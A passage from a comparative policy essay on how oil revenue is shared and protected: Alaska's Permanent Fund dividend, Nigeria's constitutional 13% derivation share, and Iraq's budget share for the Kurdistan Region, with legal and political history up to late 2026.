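Hammond predicted that the dividend would protect the fund. Whether voters would protect the dividend is a separate question. The principal's survival is weak evidence for his prediction, because the constitution would have protected the principal even without the dividend. The earnings reserve is a better test, because a simple majority of the legislature has always been able to spend it.

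Alaska's voters seem to have protected the money for dividends for years. The 1999 referendum is the clearest case, since politicians openly wanted the income, had the legal power to take it and backed off after the public objected. Once the state ran short of other money, voters could no longer protect it. They may have succeeded earlier only because oil revenue usually meant the state didn't have to choose between dividends and services.

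Politicians then cut the dividend and left most of the savings alone. The dividend may therefore have helped the fund in a way Hammond did not intend. Without a dividend to cut, a legislature facing a large deficit might have spent the earnings reserve instead.

Elections since 2016 show that voters care about the dividend but have trouble getting politicians to pay it in full. Dunleavy won in 2018 after promising to restore the full formula, while Walker dropped out of the race. The legislature then refused to pay the full amount. Dunleavy could tell voters that he had asked for the money, and legislators could each blame colleagues, the governor or the three-quarters rule. Dunleavy won again in 2022, the year of the $3,284 payment.

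Candidates can also promise a large dividend without saying where the money will come from. Brad Keithley, who campaigns for larger dividends, complains about this in *The Big Lie* (2026). When a newspaper asked legislative candidates what dividend they wanted and how they would pay for it, Representative Jubilee Underwood supported a "meaningful and sustainable" payment within existing revenue, and preferred economic growth and spending control to new taxes. Voters can't tell from that answer whether she would vote for $1,000 or $3,000, so they can't easily punish her for breaking the promise.

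Ending the dividend completely would be more conspicuous. Walker, who ran for governor again in 2026, proposed replacing it with a single payment of $10,000 (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). Paying 674,000 people would cost about $6.7 billion, or ten years of $1,000 dividends. At a 5% interest rate, a permanent dividend of $1,000 a year is worth $20,000 today, and one of $3,650 a year is worth $73,000. Someone who expects politicians to keep cutting the dividend might still take the $10,000.

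By August, Walker wanted to "pay a dividend", according to the headline of Stone's *Former Alaska Gov. Bill Walker wants to boost development* (2026). He was not among the four leading candidates in the primary results that Stone reported in *Kreiss-Tomkins, Begich, Wilson and Bronson lead in governor primary results* (2026), though voters may have had many reasons other than the dividend for preferring someone else. Still, no governor or legislature has yet abolished the dividend, even while paying a third of the formula amount. This suggests politicians see a large difference between a small payment and none.

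### Is the fund keeping its value?

The constitution protects the dollar amount of the principal, but inflation can erode its purchasing power. The state can prevent this by moving some of each year's earnings into the principal. It has not done so for two years, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). At 3% inflation, two years without a transfer would reduce the real value of the existing principal by nearly 6%.

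The fund as a whole is still growing, but the part that the constitution protects has not kept up. In the year to June 2026, the fund earned $8.19 billion under the legal definition and sent $3.8 billion to the state. The remaining $4.4 billion or so stayed invested in the earnings reserve, where a simple majority can spend it.

Alaska's 5% draw also requires higher investment returns than Norway's 3% limit. The draw is based on the fund's average value over earlier years, and because the fund has been growing, $3.8 billion was only about 4.1% of its value in June 2026. That share would rise to 5% if growth stopped. A fund that paid out 5% of its value every year and earned 4% after inflation would lose about a tenth of its purchasing power in a decade.

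### Dividends or services

Critics of the dividend argue that it takes money from schools, roads and other services. The 2026 budget deal added $144 million for education, about as much as it would cost to raise every dividend by $215. Paying the formula amount instead of the $1,000 dividend would have cost about $1.7 billion more, in a total budget of roughly $13 billion.

In 2019 Governor Dunleavy tried to pay for larger dividends by cutting services. He vetoed more than $400 million of spending, including about $130 million for the University of Alaska, but restored part of the money after protests and a campaign to remove him from office. Voters who depend on public services turned out to be easier to mobilise than voters whose dividend was smaller than the formula promised, since a student who might lose a degree programme has more at stake than someone who might lose a few hundred dollars.

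Supporters reply that dividends and services compete only because Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax. Keithley (2026), in *The fiscal amendment*, argues that withholding dividends lets wealthy residents, people from other states and oil companies avoid paying for government. Cutting the 2026 payment from $3,650 to $1,200 cost each recipient $2,450, or $9,800 for a family of four. That is nearly a quarter of a $40,000 income but less than 2.5% of a $400,000 income, and few legislatures would pass an income tax with those rates.

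This is a strong objection to balancing the budget through dividend cuts alone. It doesn't show that $3,650 is the right payment, because Alaska could tax high incomes and spend the proceeds on schools. But the dividend has made such a tax harder to enact in one respect, since voters who are used to receiving money from the state may resist paying taxes to it. A legislature that can quietly reduce the dividend also has less need to tax them.

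Research gives little support to the fear that the dividend discourages work. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a combination of other states that had resembled it before 1982. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people may have worked fewer hours, but residents also spent their dividends locally, which would have created work for others. The payments were never enough to live on, so the finding may not apply to much larger payments.

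The effect on poverty is clearer. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage estimated that the dividend kept roughly 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line each year. Indigenous Alaskans benefited especially, because many rural villages have few paid jobs. Those estimates cover years when the state still paid the full formula amount, so a $1,000 dividend would presumably keep fewer people out of poverty.

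### Putting the dividend in the constitution

Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, a Democrat, won the November 2026 election for governor with 50.8% of the vote (Bickerton, *Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins Makes History With Alaska Victory*). He is due to take office on 7 December. Democrats gained across the country that month as voters turned against President Trump over living costs and the war in Iran, so the result is weak evidence of what Alaskans want done with the dividend.

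Kreiss-Tomkins wants to change the part of the constitution that governs the Permanent Fund. One proposal would merge the principal and the earnings reserve into a single account. Now, a run of bad investment years could empty the reserve and leave the state unable to make its usual draw, even with tens of billions of dollars in the principal. A merged fund could still cover the draw. Keithley objects that this would let the government spend money that the constitution now protects, and he wants any merger to come with a guaranteed dividend and a tighter limit on state spending.

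Kreiss-Tomkins has said he would consider a constitutional dividend as part of a compromise that also rewrites the formula and raises new revenue. Proposals for such a dividend differ in how much they would leave to politicians. An amendment he proposed as a legislator, in a version that a House committee adopted as its working draft in 2022, would have required lawmakers to appropriate dividends under a formula set by ordinary law. A later legislature could still have met that requirement by passing a less generous formula. The Alaska Legislature's *SJR 23*, from the 2025–26 session, would pay dividends without an appropriation, so a governor would have nothing to veto. Writing the formula into the constitution would also stop the legislature from changing it by an ordinary vote.

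Keithley favours a constitutional formula that gives residents half of each draw. A 2021 working group that Kreiss-Tomkins helped to lead recommended working towards the same split. Half of a $3.8 billion draw would be $1.9 billion, or roughly $2,900 each for 650,000 people. Keithley calculates that an even split would cost an average of $975 million a year less than the existing formula from fiscal year 2028 to 2036, but the state does not pay the amount that formula sets. An even split would cost about $1.2 billion a year more than a $1,000 dividend, which costs $674 million, and lawmakers would have to cover the difference through taxes, cuts or new oil revenue.

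An amendment needs two-thirds of each chamber and then a majority of voters, so Kreiss-Tomkins cannot pass one alone, but he will soon control the veto that Walker used in 2016. In 2019, as a legislator trying to override Dunleavy's cuts, Kreiss-Tomkins argued that the governor has too much power over the budget, according to *What 17 years of Kreiss-Tomkins' writing shows about how he thinks* (Green, 2026).

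## Nigeria: does a constitution protect the share of oil-producing states?

Nigeria already has the kind of constitutional guarantee that some Alaskans want for their dividend. Section 162(2) of its 1999 constitution entitles states that produce oil and other natural resources to "not less than thirteen per cent" of the revenue from those resources.

The 13% share has stood for 27 years. But it applies only to money that reaches a particular government account, and federal governments have repeatedly taken some out first. A 2021 law let the national oil company keep so much of the revenue from some contracts that 13% of the remainder was only about 5% of the total.

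### A bargain struck before anyone knew who would win

Derivation, the principle of dividing revenue according to where it was raised, predates Nigeria's oil industry. A British official recommended it in 1946 as the main way to divide colonial revenue among Nigeria's three regions, and *Oil and the Politics of Revenue Allocation in Nigeria* (Uche and Uche, 2004) traces the later arguments about it. Cocoa made the West rich, so its politicians wanted each region to keep what it earned. The East had little to sell and wanted more sharing. From 1953 each region received all the rents and royalties from minerals mined there.

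Companies then found oil in the East. In 1958 the colonial government asked Jeremy Raisman and Ronald Tress to review the system. Oil brought in only about £65,000 a year, but they thought this revenue could grow enough to upset the balance between the regions. They recommended changing the rule at once, while nobody knew which region would gain the most. The producing region would get 50% of the rents and royalties, the federal government 20%, and a pool for the regions 30%.

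The Windfall Clause applies the same reasoning to AI companies, that sharing is easier to agree on before anyone knows who will win. This worked at first in Nigeria, where the independence constitution of 1960 and its successor of 1963 both included the 50% share. The share did not last once it was clear which regions would gain and the army was in power.

The fall from 50% to 13% looks worse than it is, because the two percentages apply to different revenue. The 1960 share covered only royalties and mining rents, while today's covers all revenue that comes directly from natural resources, including taxes on oil profits. If royalties and rents make up 20% of oil revenue, the 1960 rule pays only 10% of the total. It pays more than today's rule only when royalties and rents exceed 26% of oil revenue. However, the 1960 rule also covered offshore oil, which later became very important.

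### From half to 1%

The army seized power in January 1966. In May 1967 its leader, Yakubu Gowon, divided Nigeria's four regions into 12 states. The new borders put the main oil areas of the East into two states for minority ethnic groups and left the Igbo, the East's largest group, with a poor, landlocked one. The East's governor declared independence as Biafra within days, and the civil war that followed lasted until January 1970.

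After the war, the oil lay in small states whose people had little influence over the federal government. Their share then shrank in steps:

| Year | Who held power | Share of the producing areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Elected government | 50% of royalties and mining rents, on land and offshore |
| 1971 | General Gowon | Nothing from offshore oil |
| 1975 | General Gowon | 20% of rents and royalties on land |
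| 1981 | President Shagari, elected | 2% paid to states, 3% to a federally run fund |
| 1982 | President Shagari, elected | Fund cut to 1.5% |
| 1984 | General Buhari | 2% paid to states, 1.5% to the fund |
| 1992 | General Babangida | 1% paid to states, 3% to a federal commission |

Military rule made the early cuts easy because Gowon could issue a decree without a vote. In 1969 the states' finance commissioners rejected a plan to give the federal government most of the money from offshore oil, but Gowon took it anyway two years later. Shagari's elected government also kept the producing states' share below 10%. Most Nigerian voters lived in states without oil, so democracy alone gave the producing areas little protection.

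Oil had also come to supply more than 80% of federal revenue, so a percentage that had cost other regions almost nothing in 1958 was now very expensive for them. Uche and Uche quote two writers, Letton and Phillips, who observed in 1980 that even a 20% share left the oil states with a lot of money, so "we had to look for reasons why it should not exist at all". This illustrates the commitment problem, because the amount owed had grown with no increase in the penalty for not paying it.

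In the 1990s, communities in the Niger Delta, where most of the oil is, protested against spills, gas flares and poverty. Human Rights Watch traced the cycle of protest and repression partly to the revenue formula. In 1994 the military government of Sani Abacha held a constitutional conference, where the producing states asked for a return to the shares of the 1950s. The conference agreed on 13%. The following year Abacha's government hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other activists from Ogoniland, an oil area in the delta. The 13% share became law only when the army handed over power in May 1999.

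### How the Federation Account works

Nigeria shares its oil money through the Federation Account, in four steps:

1. Oil companies pay royalties and taxes, and the state also receives a share of the oil itself under its contracts with them.
2. Federal agencies and the national oil company, NNPC, pay this money into the account. Section 162(1) of the constitution requires the federal government to pay in all the revenue it collects, with a few exceptions.
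3. Each month a committee of federal and state officials sets aside 13% of the revenue from natural resources and divides it among the producing states according to how much each produced.
4. The committee divides everything else among the federal government (52.68%), the 36 states (26.72%) and the local governments (20.60%).

The producing states therefore receive ₦130 of every ₦1,000 in oil revenue. Of the remaining ₦870, the federal government receives about ₦458, local governments ₦179, and all the states, including the producing ones, ₦232. If nine states produced all the oil and the 36 states split the ₦232 equally, each producing state would receive about ₦21 on average and each of the others about ₦6.50.

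The split in step 4 may change soon. Mohammed Shehu, chairman of the commission that advises on it, told newspaper editors in August 2026 that the commission had finished a review and had proposals ready to send on (Adara (2026), in *RMAFC Chairman engages media editors, discloses progress on new revenue allocation formula*). A new law has already changed how Nigeria divides value-added tax, which has a separate formula. It cut the federal share to 10% and raised the states' share to 55% (Fabunmi (2026), in *VAT reform pays off as states secure N2.37tn allocation*), which helps states with many shoppers more than those with a lot of oil.

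### Where does a state end?

How much a state receives from a fixed percentage of oil revenue depends on which oil counts. After 1999 the federal government maintained that offshore oil did not come from any state. The coastal state of Akwa Ibom complained that the government was withholding 40% of its derivation money, a little over ₦15 billion. In effect, the state was receiving 7.8% instead of 13%.

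In 2001, the federal government sued all 36 states to settle where the coastal states' territory ended. In the Supreme Court of Nigeria's *Attorney-General of the Federation v Attorney-General of Abia State & 35 Others* (2002), the eight coastal states argued that their territory extended out to sea. Justice Michael Ogundare, who wrote the lead judgment, cited colonial orders that gave the southern boundary of the old regions as "the Sea". He reasoned that the sea was therefore outside the regions, and that the land ended at the low-water mark under the common law Nigeria had inherited from Britain.

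The coastal states pointed out that earlier governments had paid them for offshore oil. Ogundare replied that the 1960 constitution had a clause treating the continental shelf as part of the adjoining region for this purpose, and that the 1999 constitution did not. A state with ₦100 of oil revenue from land and ₦150 from the sea would now receive ₦13 instead of ₦32.50, a cut of 60%, even though the rate was still 13%.

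The Supreme Court of Nigeria also refused to calculate what the producing states were owed from the 13% then in use. The constitution sets a minimum, but no law had fixed the actual figure. Ogundare called the 13% a rule of thumb or gentleman's agreement, and choosing the figure was up to the president or the legislature.

However, the states won on deductions. Since 1989, military governments had deducted what they called "first charges" from the account before sharing it, to pay for foreign debt, NNPC projects and the government's part of joint ventures with oil companies. Uche and Uche report that the ruling ended this practice. According to an American diplomatic cable published as Scoop's *Cablegate*, only the 13% and a few small charges could be deducted first after the ruling.

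The judges also struck down special funds that took 7.5% of the account. President Olusegun Obasanjo then issued an order that added this 7.5% to the federal government's share, raising it from 48.5% to 56%. All 36 states sued over the order, as the legal writer PaulPipar describes in *Attorney-General Of Abia State & Ors v. Attorney-General Of The Federation*. Later adjustments lowered the federal share to the present 52.68%.

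#### The settlement of 2004

Obasanjo had won the offshore case, but the ruling had caused uproar in the coastal states and he faced an election in April 2003. Two months before the vote, a Nigerian newspaper reported that he had agreed to give those states derivation on oil in water up to 200 metres deep. A law passed in 2004 did this by treating the seabed out to that depth as part of the adjoining state. Northern states, which stood to lose money, challenged the law, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 2005.

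The coastal states recovered through politics much of what they had lost in court. But their offshore share now depends on an ordinary law, which a later legislature could repeal. The law also covers only water up to 200 metres deep, and big fields such as Bonga and Agbami lie under more than 1,000 metres. As production moves into deeper water, a smaller share of it counts towards the 13%.

### How a fixed percentage shrinks

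The constitution guarantees oil-producing states 13% of the revenue "accruing to the Federation Account". The guarantee doesn't cover money that never reaches the account, so a federal government short of cash has an incentive to keep revenue out of it.

#### Savings that nobody was bound to keep

Obasanjo's government set up the Excess Crude Account in 2004 to save oil money in good years. If the budget assumed a price of $30 a barrel and oil sold for $40, the extra $10 went into the account. The idea resembled Norway's, but the account had no firm rule for withdrawals, and state governors argued that the constitution required the government to share the money at once. The account held about $20 billion at the start of 2009 and less than $4 billion by the middle of 2010.

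Oil prices had crashed in late 2008, so spending some of the savings was reasonable. Prices had largely recovered by 2010, but the account never recovered, and by 2023 it held less than $1 million.

Governments also spent money from it without first paying the producing states their 13%. In December 2022 President Muhammadu Buhari's office disclosed that it had refunded about ₦477 billion for withdrawals made between 2004 and 2019 and still owed about ₦287 billion. Together those sums are 13% of roughly ₦5.9 trillion. The refunds suggest that the guarantee has some force, because an exact percentage let the producing states calculate what was missing. But the refunds came very late, and at 12% inflation, ₦100 paid ten years late buys what ₦32 would have bought on time.

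#### Cheap petrol

For decades the government kept petrol below its market price, and NNPC recovered the cost from oil revenue before paying the rest into the account. The subsidy cost about ₦4.4 trillion in 2022, when NNPC paid in almost nothing despite high oil prices. All Nigerians who bought petrol benefited, but the producing states lost revenue from both their ordinary allocation and derivation.

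President Bola Tinubu announced the end of the subsidy in May 2023, but old claims remain. NNPC's accounts list ₦11.2 trillion that the Federation owes it, after an adjustment for what the company calls energy security costs (Mojeed (2026), in *NNPC's Federation receivables fall to ₦11.2 trillion after energy security costs offset*). If NNPC ever collects that debt by holding back oil revenue, the states will pay for spending they did not choose by receiving less in future years.

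#### The 2021 petroleum law

The Petroleum Industry Act of 2021 brought back large deductions, this time with the legislature's approval. It let NNPC keep 30% of the Federation's profit oil and gas as a management fee and another 30% for exploring new areas. Profit oil is the oil left after costs are deducted under a production-sharing contract.

If a field on land produced ₦1,000 in profit oil, the company would keep ₦600 and pay ₦400 into the account. The producing state's 13% would be ₦52, or 5.2% of the ₦1,000. Many production-sharing contracts cover deepwater fields, where states have no derivation claim, so the producing states lost less overall than this example implies. Every state still lost part of its ordinary allocation.

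Tinubu ended both deductions by executive order on 13 February 2026. The presidency complained in *President Tinubu Signs Executive Order for Direct Remittance of Oil and Gas* (State House, 2026) that the act's deductions diverted more than two-thirds of what the account might have received. The order also requires contractors to pay the government's share directly into the account rather than through NNPC.

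The federal government had its own good reason to do this, because when the ₦600 in the example goes into the account, it gains ₦275 and the producing state gains ₦78. The producing states benefited because their interests happened to match those of the much stronger federal government. They can't count on that when the federal government itself controls the deducted money, as it did with the first charges.

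#### Has the order worked?

Olaoluwa reports in *NNPCL battles liquidity pressure under Tinubu's direct revenue remittance order* that all three levels of government have received record sums since the order, while NNPC has run short of cash and stopped sending staff abroad for training. The June 2026 distribution came to ₦2.551 trillion (Business Hallmark's *Revenue windfall boosts government coffers as FAAC shares ₦2.55tn*). But tax and customs receipts also rose, and the war with Iran pushed up oil prices, so the order accounts for only part of the increase.

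From January to October 2026, NNPC paid in ₦743.72 billion of profits from production-sharing contracts, less than half of the planned ₦1.64 trillion, allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reported on 7 December. It also paid none of the ₦1.29 trillion in budgeted dividends. This does not prove that the company held money back. In October, for example, it lifted 24% less crude oil than planned, and it reports that it passed on everything it received that month. But the shortfall does show that states cannot rely on a budget forecast to predict what they will get.

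The order may not last. Chambers' *The President's Executive Order on Federation Oil and Gas Revenues*, a legal analysis, argues that a president can't repeal an act of the legislature by executive order, so the deductions are arguably still law. It also says the deductions may have been unconstitutional from the start, because section 162(1) requires the government to pay its revenue into the account. Only a court ruling or an amendment to the act would settle the matter. Tinubu has promised a review of the act, but until the act is amended, a later president could withdraw the order and let NNPC resume the deductions.

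### What armed revolt won

People in the delta can stop oil production, which gives the producing states leverage that Alaskans lack. From 2006, an armed group called the Movement for the Emancipation of the Niger Delta blew up pipelines and kidnapped oil workers, demanding local control of oil. The attacks, along with widespread theft, shut down a large part of Nigeria's production.

In 2009 President Umaru Yar'Adua offered the fighters an amnesty, with training and ₦65,000 a month each. About 30,000 people eventually enrolled, so the stipends alone cost roughly ₦23 billion a year, much less than the value of the lost oil. Production recovered quickly.

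But the derivation share stayed at 13%. The amnesty paid people who could cause damage, which encouraged them to stop but also gave others a reason to launch attacks. In 2016, after Buhari's government moved to cut the programme, a new group called the Niger Delta Avengers bombed pipelines and export facilities, and output fell to its lowest level in decades. The government then restored much of the money. The Avengers had other grievances, including the prosecution of a former militant leader, but the episode fits the view that the payments lasted because stopping them was expensive.

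Revolt cannot explain why the 13% share was agreed, because the agreement came more than ten years before the worst attacks. The protests of the early 1990s probably helped bring it about, and fear of more violence may have helped keep it in place.

#### Why nobody has repealed the 13%

The constitution's amendment rule protects the producing states' share less than it appears to. An amendment needs a two-thirds majority in each house of the National Assembly and the approval of 24 of the 36 state legislatures. The nine main producing states are too few to block one at either stage, so the other states could, in principle, abolish derivation without their consent.

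They would gain little from this. In the earlier example, abolishing the ₦130 would raise the pool for everyone from ₦870 to ₦1,000, or 15%, and that gain would disappear if angry communities shut down a seventh of production. In October 2026 the Pan Niger Delta Forum, which represents leaders from the region, demanded that the share rise to 50% (Ogundapo (2026), in *PANDEF demands 50% derivation allocation for oil-producing states*). That would shrink the general pool from ₦870 to ₦500, a 43% loss for every state without oil. The 13% share may have lasted partly because it is small enough for the majority to tolerate.

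Because the total is fixed, the producing states also compete with each other, and money that one state wins in a dispute over oil wells comes from its neighbour rather than the federal government. The revenue commission recently moved 17 wells from Imo State to Rivers State after a Supreme Court judgment. In November it began another inspection of wells, where Shehu called for a fair division of the 13% (Obiechina (2026), in *RMAFC advocates fair share of 13% revenue derivation among oil producing states*).

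### Who received the money

Derivation money goes to state governments, and the constitution does not require them to spend any of it in the villages next to the wells. A governor can do a great deal with the money or steal it. James Ibori, who governed Delta State from 1999 to 2007, pleaded guilty in London in 2012 to laundering tens of millions of dollars and received a 13-year prison sentence. Diepreye Alamieyeseigha, a former governor of Bayelsa State, pleaded guilty to corruption charges in Nigeria in 2007.

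Other spending produced visible projects, such as the airport, stadium and airline in Akwa Ibom. When the refunds for the Excess Crude Account arrived, Rivers State's governor, Nyesom Wike, said they had paid for his flyovers and other projects, and invited neighbouring governors to explain what they had done with theirs. Residents of those states learned about the refunds this way, which suggests how little they could check. Unlike Alaskans, who know what their dividend should be because each of them receives it, a resident of Bayelsa has to work out how much the state received before asking how it was spent.

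Under the 2021 petroleum law, some oil money is meant to reach communities without passing through the governors. Oil companies must set up trusts for the communities where they work and pay into them 3% of the previous year's operating costs. Many communities had asked for 10%. A company that spends ₦200 to produce ₦1,000 of oil would pay ₦6, and would still pay about ₦6 if the price of oil doubled. This makes the payments steadier than derivation but gives communities almost no share in a boom.

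If people damage oil facilities, the cost of repairs comes out of their community's trust. The rule gives residents a reason to protect pipelines, but it also punishes a whole village for what a few armed men do. Tinubu's order removes another source of help by sending fines for gas flaring to the Federation Account. Under the 2021 law, those fines went to a fund meant partly to support communities harmed by the flares.

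Uche and Uche want a return to derivation as the main rule, because they think shared oil money has made states lazy. They note that in 1956 the Eastern Region, which then had little mineral income, introduced a modern income tax and taxes on entertainment, petrol and beer. By the early 1990s the states raised only 17.8% of their recurrent revenue themselves, and 70% came from the Federation Account. A larger derivation share might push states without oil to collect more tax. But it would also give the producing states more money that they had not raised from their own residents, which is worrying given the records of Ibori and Alamieyeseigha.

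## Iraq: oil revenue shared with Kurdistan and with Kuwait

Iraq has owed part of its oil money to the Kurdistan Region, a self-governing area in the north whose people vote in Iraqi elections, and to a United Nations fund that compensated victims of Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. By January 2022, Iraq had paid the fund the full $52.4 billion it owed. But Kurdistan has gone without its payments for months or years at a time, and its share of the national budget has fallen from 17% to 12.67%.

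The UN Security Council required Iraq to pay for its invasion of Kuwait after a US-led coalition had defeated Iraq's army, whereas Iraqi politicians negotiated Kurdistan's share among themselves. The comparison therefore offers little evidence about how to persuade a government to share its money, but it helps explain what keeps a government paying.

### What the constitution leaves open

Iraq's 1970 constitution put the central government in direct charge of natural resources, according to Al Moumin's *Legal framework for managing oil in Iraq*. The constitution that voters approved in 2005 divided control without making clear who had how much of it. Article 111, in the translation published by the Asia Pacific Forum, makes oil and gas the property of all Iraqis "in all the regions and governorates" (provinces), but it doesn't name anyone to manage or sell the oil and gas.

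Under Article 112 of Iraq's constitution, the federal government manages oil and gas from "present fields" together with the regions and provinces that produce them. The Asia Pacific Forum text requires the government to distribute the revenue fairly and in proportion to population, with a temporary extra share for areas that the former regime deprived or that were damaged later. A law was supposed to settle the details, but parliament had still not passed one twenty years later.

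The words "present fields" have caused much dispute. Suppose a company finds oil in Kurdistan in 2008. The regional government, based in Erbil, argues that Article 112 does not cover the new field, and that powers the constitution does not give to the federal government belong to the regions. The federal government in Baghdad replies that the oil still belongs to all Iraqis, and that another clause of Article 112 requires the two governments to jointly set policy for developing oil and gas.

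Article 121 of Iraq's constitution entitles each region to a fair share of national revenue, taking account of its resources, needs and population. It gives no percentage and no method for weighing these factors. A region with 14% of the population could ask for more than 14% because it was poor, or the federal government could offer less because the region had its own oil. The article also lets a region change how a national law applies on its territory, unless the constitution reserves the subject for the federal government. The federal government says that oil is a reserved subject, and Kurdistan says that it is not.

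The vagueness may have helped the constitution pass, because with a precise formula every group would have known what it stood to lose. Sunni Arabs feared that autonomy for the Kurdish north and the Shia south would cost them oil revenue, and they could have defeated the draft with a two-thirds "no" vote in three of the 18 provinces, according to BBC News' *Sunnis rally against Iraq charter* (2005).

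### What 17% was worth

Kurdistan's 17% share came from a political agreement in 2004, and legislators put it in each national budget until 2017. It needed a new vote every year, whereas Nigeria wrote its producing states' 13% into its constitution. Kurdistan's share also differs from Nigeria's because it is a share of national spending, which Iraq pays for mostly with oil from the south. Nobody could check whether 17% matched the region's population, because Iraq held no full census between 1987 and 2024.

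The government deducted "sovereign" expenses, such as defence, diplomacy and foreign debt, before calculating Kurdistan's 17% share. If the budget were 100 and sovereign expenses were 30, Kurdistan would receive 17% of 70, or 11.9. If the government reclassified another 10 as sovereign, Kurdistan would receive 10.2. Payments to the Kuwait fund were also deducted first, so Kurds helped pay compensation for the invasion of Kuwait by a government that had used poison gas against them.

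Another way to shrink Kurdistan's share is to calculate it from what the government spends instead of what it budgets. If Baghdad budgets 70 for shared purposes but delays projects and spends only 56, a 12.67% share falls from about 8.9 to 7.1. In Alsumaria's *إقليم كردستان يرفض الإنفاق الفعلي في مسودة موازنة 2027*, a source in Erbil's finance ministry called the term "actual spending" in the draft 2027 budget one of the main obstacles to agreement.

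### How the arrangement broke down

For years Erbil exported oil on its own through a pipeline to the Turkish port of Ceyhan, although Baghdad insists that only its marketing company, SOMO, may sell Iraqi crude abroad (Reuters' *What are the disputes between Iraq's federal government and Kurdistan region?* (2026)). When these exports began in early 2014, the federal government stopped paying Kurdistan's share of the budget, and Erbil could no longer pay its employees on time.

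Baghdad also sued in a Texas federal court to seize a tanker's cargo of Kurdish crude, and DeSmog (2014) published the constitutional articles filed in the case. The ship waited off the Texas coast for months and left without unloading. Buyers who risked a similar lawsuit had good reason to demand a discount, so Erbil lost money even on the oil it sold.

In December 2014 the two governments agreed that Erbil would deliver 550,000 barrels a day, including oil from the disputed province of Kirkuk, and Baghdad would resume paying the 17%. The deal collapsed within a year, with Erbil complaining that Baghdad had paid too little and Baghdad complaining that Erbil had delivered too little oil. Once either government believed the other had stopped complying, it had little to lose by halting its own deliveries or payments.

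In September 2017 Kurdistan held a referendum in which more than 90% of voters chose independence. Federal forces retook Kirkuk's oilfields the next month, and Erbil lost about half of its exports. In March 2018 parliament cut the region's share of the shared budget from 17% to 12.67%, a loss of about a quarter, while Kurdish members boycotted the vote. Baghdad justified the new figure by population, but it had no new census. Since the previous budget, however, Erbil had lost oil, territory and much of its bargaining power.

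In February 2022, Iraq's Federal Supreme Court struck down the 2007 law under which the Kurdistan regional government ran its own oil industry, and ordered the region to hand over its production. The regional government rejected the ruling. In March 2023, the International Chamber of Commerce in Paris ordered Turkey to pay Iraq about $1.5 billion for allowing earlier Kurdish oil exports. Turkey then shut the pipeline, and the regional government lost its main source of income.

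After that, Erbil relied on Baghdad to pay its salaries. In 2024 the Supreme Court ordered the federal government to pay the region's employees directly, but in May 2025 the federal finance ministry again stopped sending salary money, saying Kurdistan had already used up its 12.67% share. Payments resumed that summer. In September, two and a half years after the shutdown, oil started flowing to Ceyhan again, and SOMO sold it.

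The 2025 agreement promised the companies that produce Kurdistan's oil an initial $16 a barrel and a final amount after an independent audit. In October 2026 Baghdad began paying several of them according to their contracts with Erbil, which it had once sued to invalidate (Van Heuvelen (2026), in *Baghdad starts top-up payments to KRG oil companies*). The companies had simpler leverage than the region did because they could stop investing if nobody paid them.

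### The dispute in late 2026

The war on Iran cut Iraq's oil exports and left the government short of money. *Iraq's biggest ever budget for 2027 built for boom times* (Mahmoud, 2026) reports that the central bank devalued the dinar in October and that the draft 2027 budget proposed asking the IMF for a bailout. At 217.2 trillion dinars, the draft was still the largest budget in Iraq's history. A government spokesman told PeyamaKurd that it also gave priority to a sovereign fund for future generations (*Li Iraqê krîza budçeyê*, 2026).

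Baghdad needed Erbil less by the time they were arguing over the budget. The war should have strengthened Erbil's position, because most Iraqi oil leaves through the Gulf, which the pipeline to Turkey avoids. But oil revenue had returned to pre-war levels by October, according to Iraq Oil Report, the trade publication where Van Heuvelen writes. In November the publication reported that the federal government's own pipeline was ready to send oil to Turkey again.

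Erbil rejected the 12.67% share in September and asked for at least 14%, the figure it takes from the 2024 census (Alsumaria's *إقليم كردستان يرفض حصة 12.67% من الموازنة ويطالب برفعها إلى 14%* (2026)). If sovereign expenses took 30% of the draft budget, the difference would be about 2 trillion dinars a year, or close to 2 million dinars for each of the roughly one million people the region pays. Sherwan Dubardani, a Kurdish member of parliament, complained in October that the draft would actually give the region less than 12% when it was due 14.14% (PeyamaKurd's *Projeyasaya budçeyê karesat e, aliyên Kurdistanî yekdeng in* (2026)).

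The condition attached to Kurdistan's share may matter more than the percentage. Under the draft budget, Kurdistan would get its money only if it delivered 400,000 barrels a day through Ceyhan, according to Rudaw's *Iraq plans joint management of Kurdistan oilfields amid budget dispute*. The region produces about 250,000 and uses 50,000, which leaves half the required amount. Legislators could therefore vote for a 14% share and the government could still legally pay nothing. The draft would also make Kurdistan hand over any natural gas it did not need, which no earlier budget had required.

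On 24 November Prime Minister Ali al-Zaidi ordered federal authorities to take over Kurdistan's border crossings and told the oil ministry to manage fields that Kurdish forces guarded in four provinces. The orders followed a smuggling investigation at the state-run North Oil Company. A week later, at a meeting hosted by Iraq's top judge, the federal and Kurdish governments resolved three of four disputed issues and agreed to form a committee to follow up on the fourth (Reuters' *Baghdad, Kurdistan governments reach agreement on three of four issues* (2026)).

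Baghdad and Erbil did not disclose what they had settled or set a timetable (Al-Anba, *الحكومة العراقية تعلن الاتفاق مع إقليم كردستان على تسوية ثلاث قضايا خلافية*, 2026). The committee is supposed to work out the terms before the 2027 budget, according to Libnanews' *Bagdad et Erbil annoncent une entente sur les recettes et les frontières* (2026). Lee's *Baghdad, Erbil Reach Partial Agreement on Kurdistan Disputes* (2026) reports that both governments also promised to comply with Iraqi court rulings. Taken literally, that would include the 2022 ruling that Erbil had rejected.

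Masoud Barzani, who leads the region's largest party, soon accused federal authorities of undermining the constitution and declared that Kurdistan "will not submit" (Aldroubi (2026), in *Iraq power struggle escalates as Baghdad and Erbil exchange heated words*). But the region was in a poor position to resist. Its second-largest party had withdrawn from the regional government in November. Van Heuvelen (2026), in *Baghdad summit cools KRG dispute but highlights eroding autonomy*, judged that Erbil risked losing key parts of its self-government and could do little about it.

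### The case for each side

Baghdad argues that if Kurds own part of the oil under Basra, people in Basra also own part of the oil under Kurdistan, so Erbil can't sell Kurdistan's oil while claiming a share of Basra's. Before the war Iraq exported roughly 3.4 million barrels a day. Kurdistan's 200,000 would be about 6% of that, while the region asks for 14% of the shared budget.

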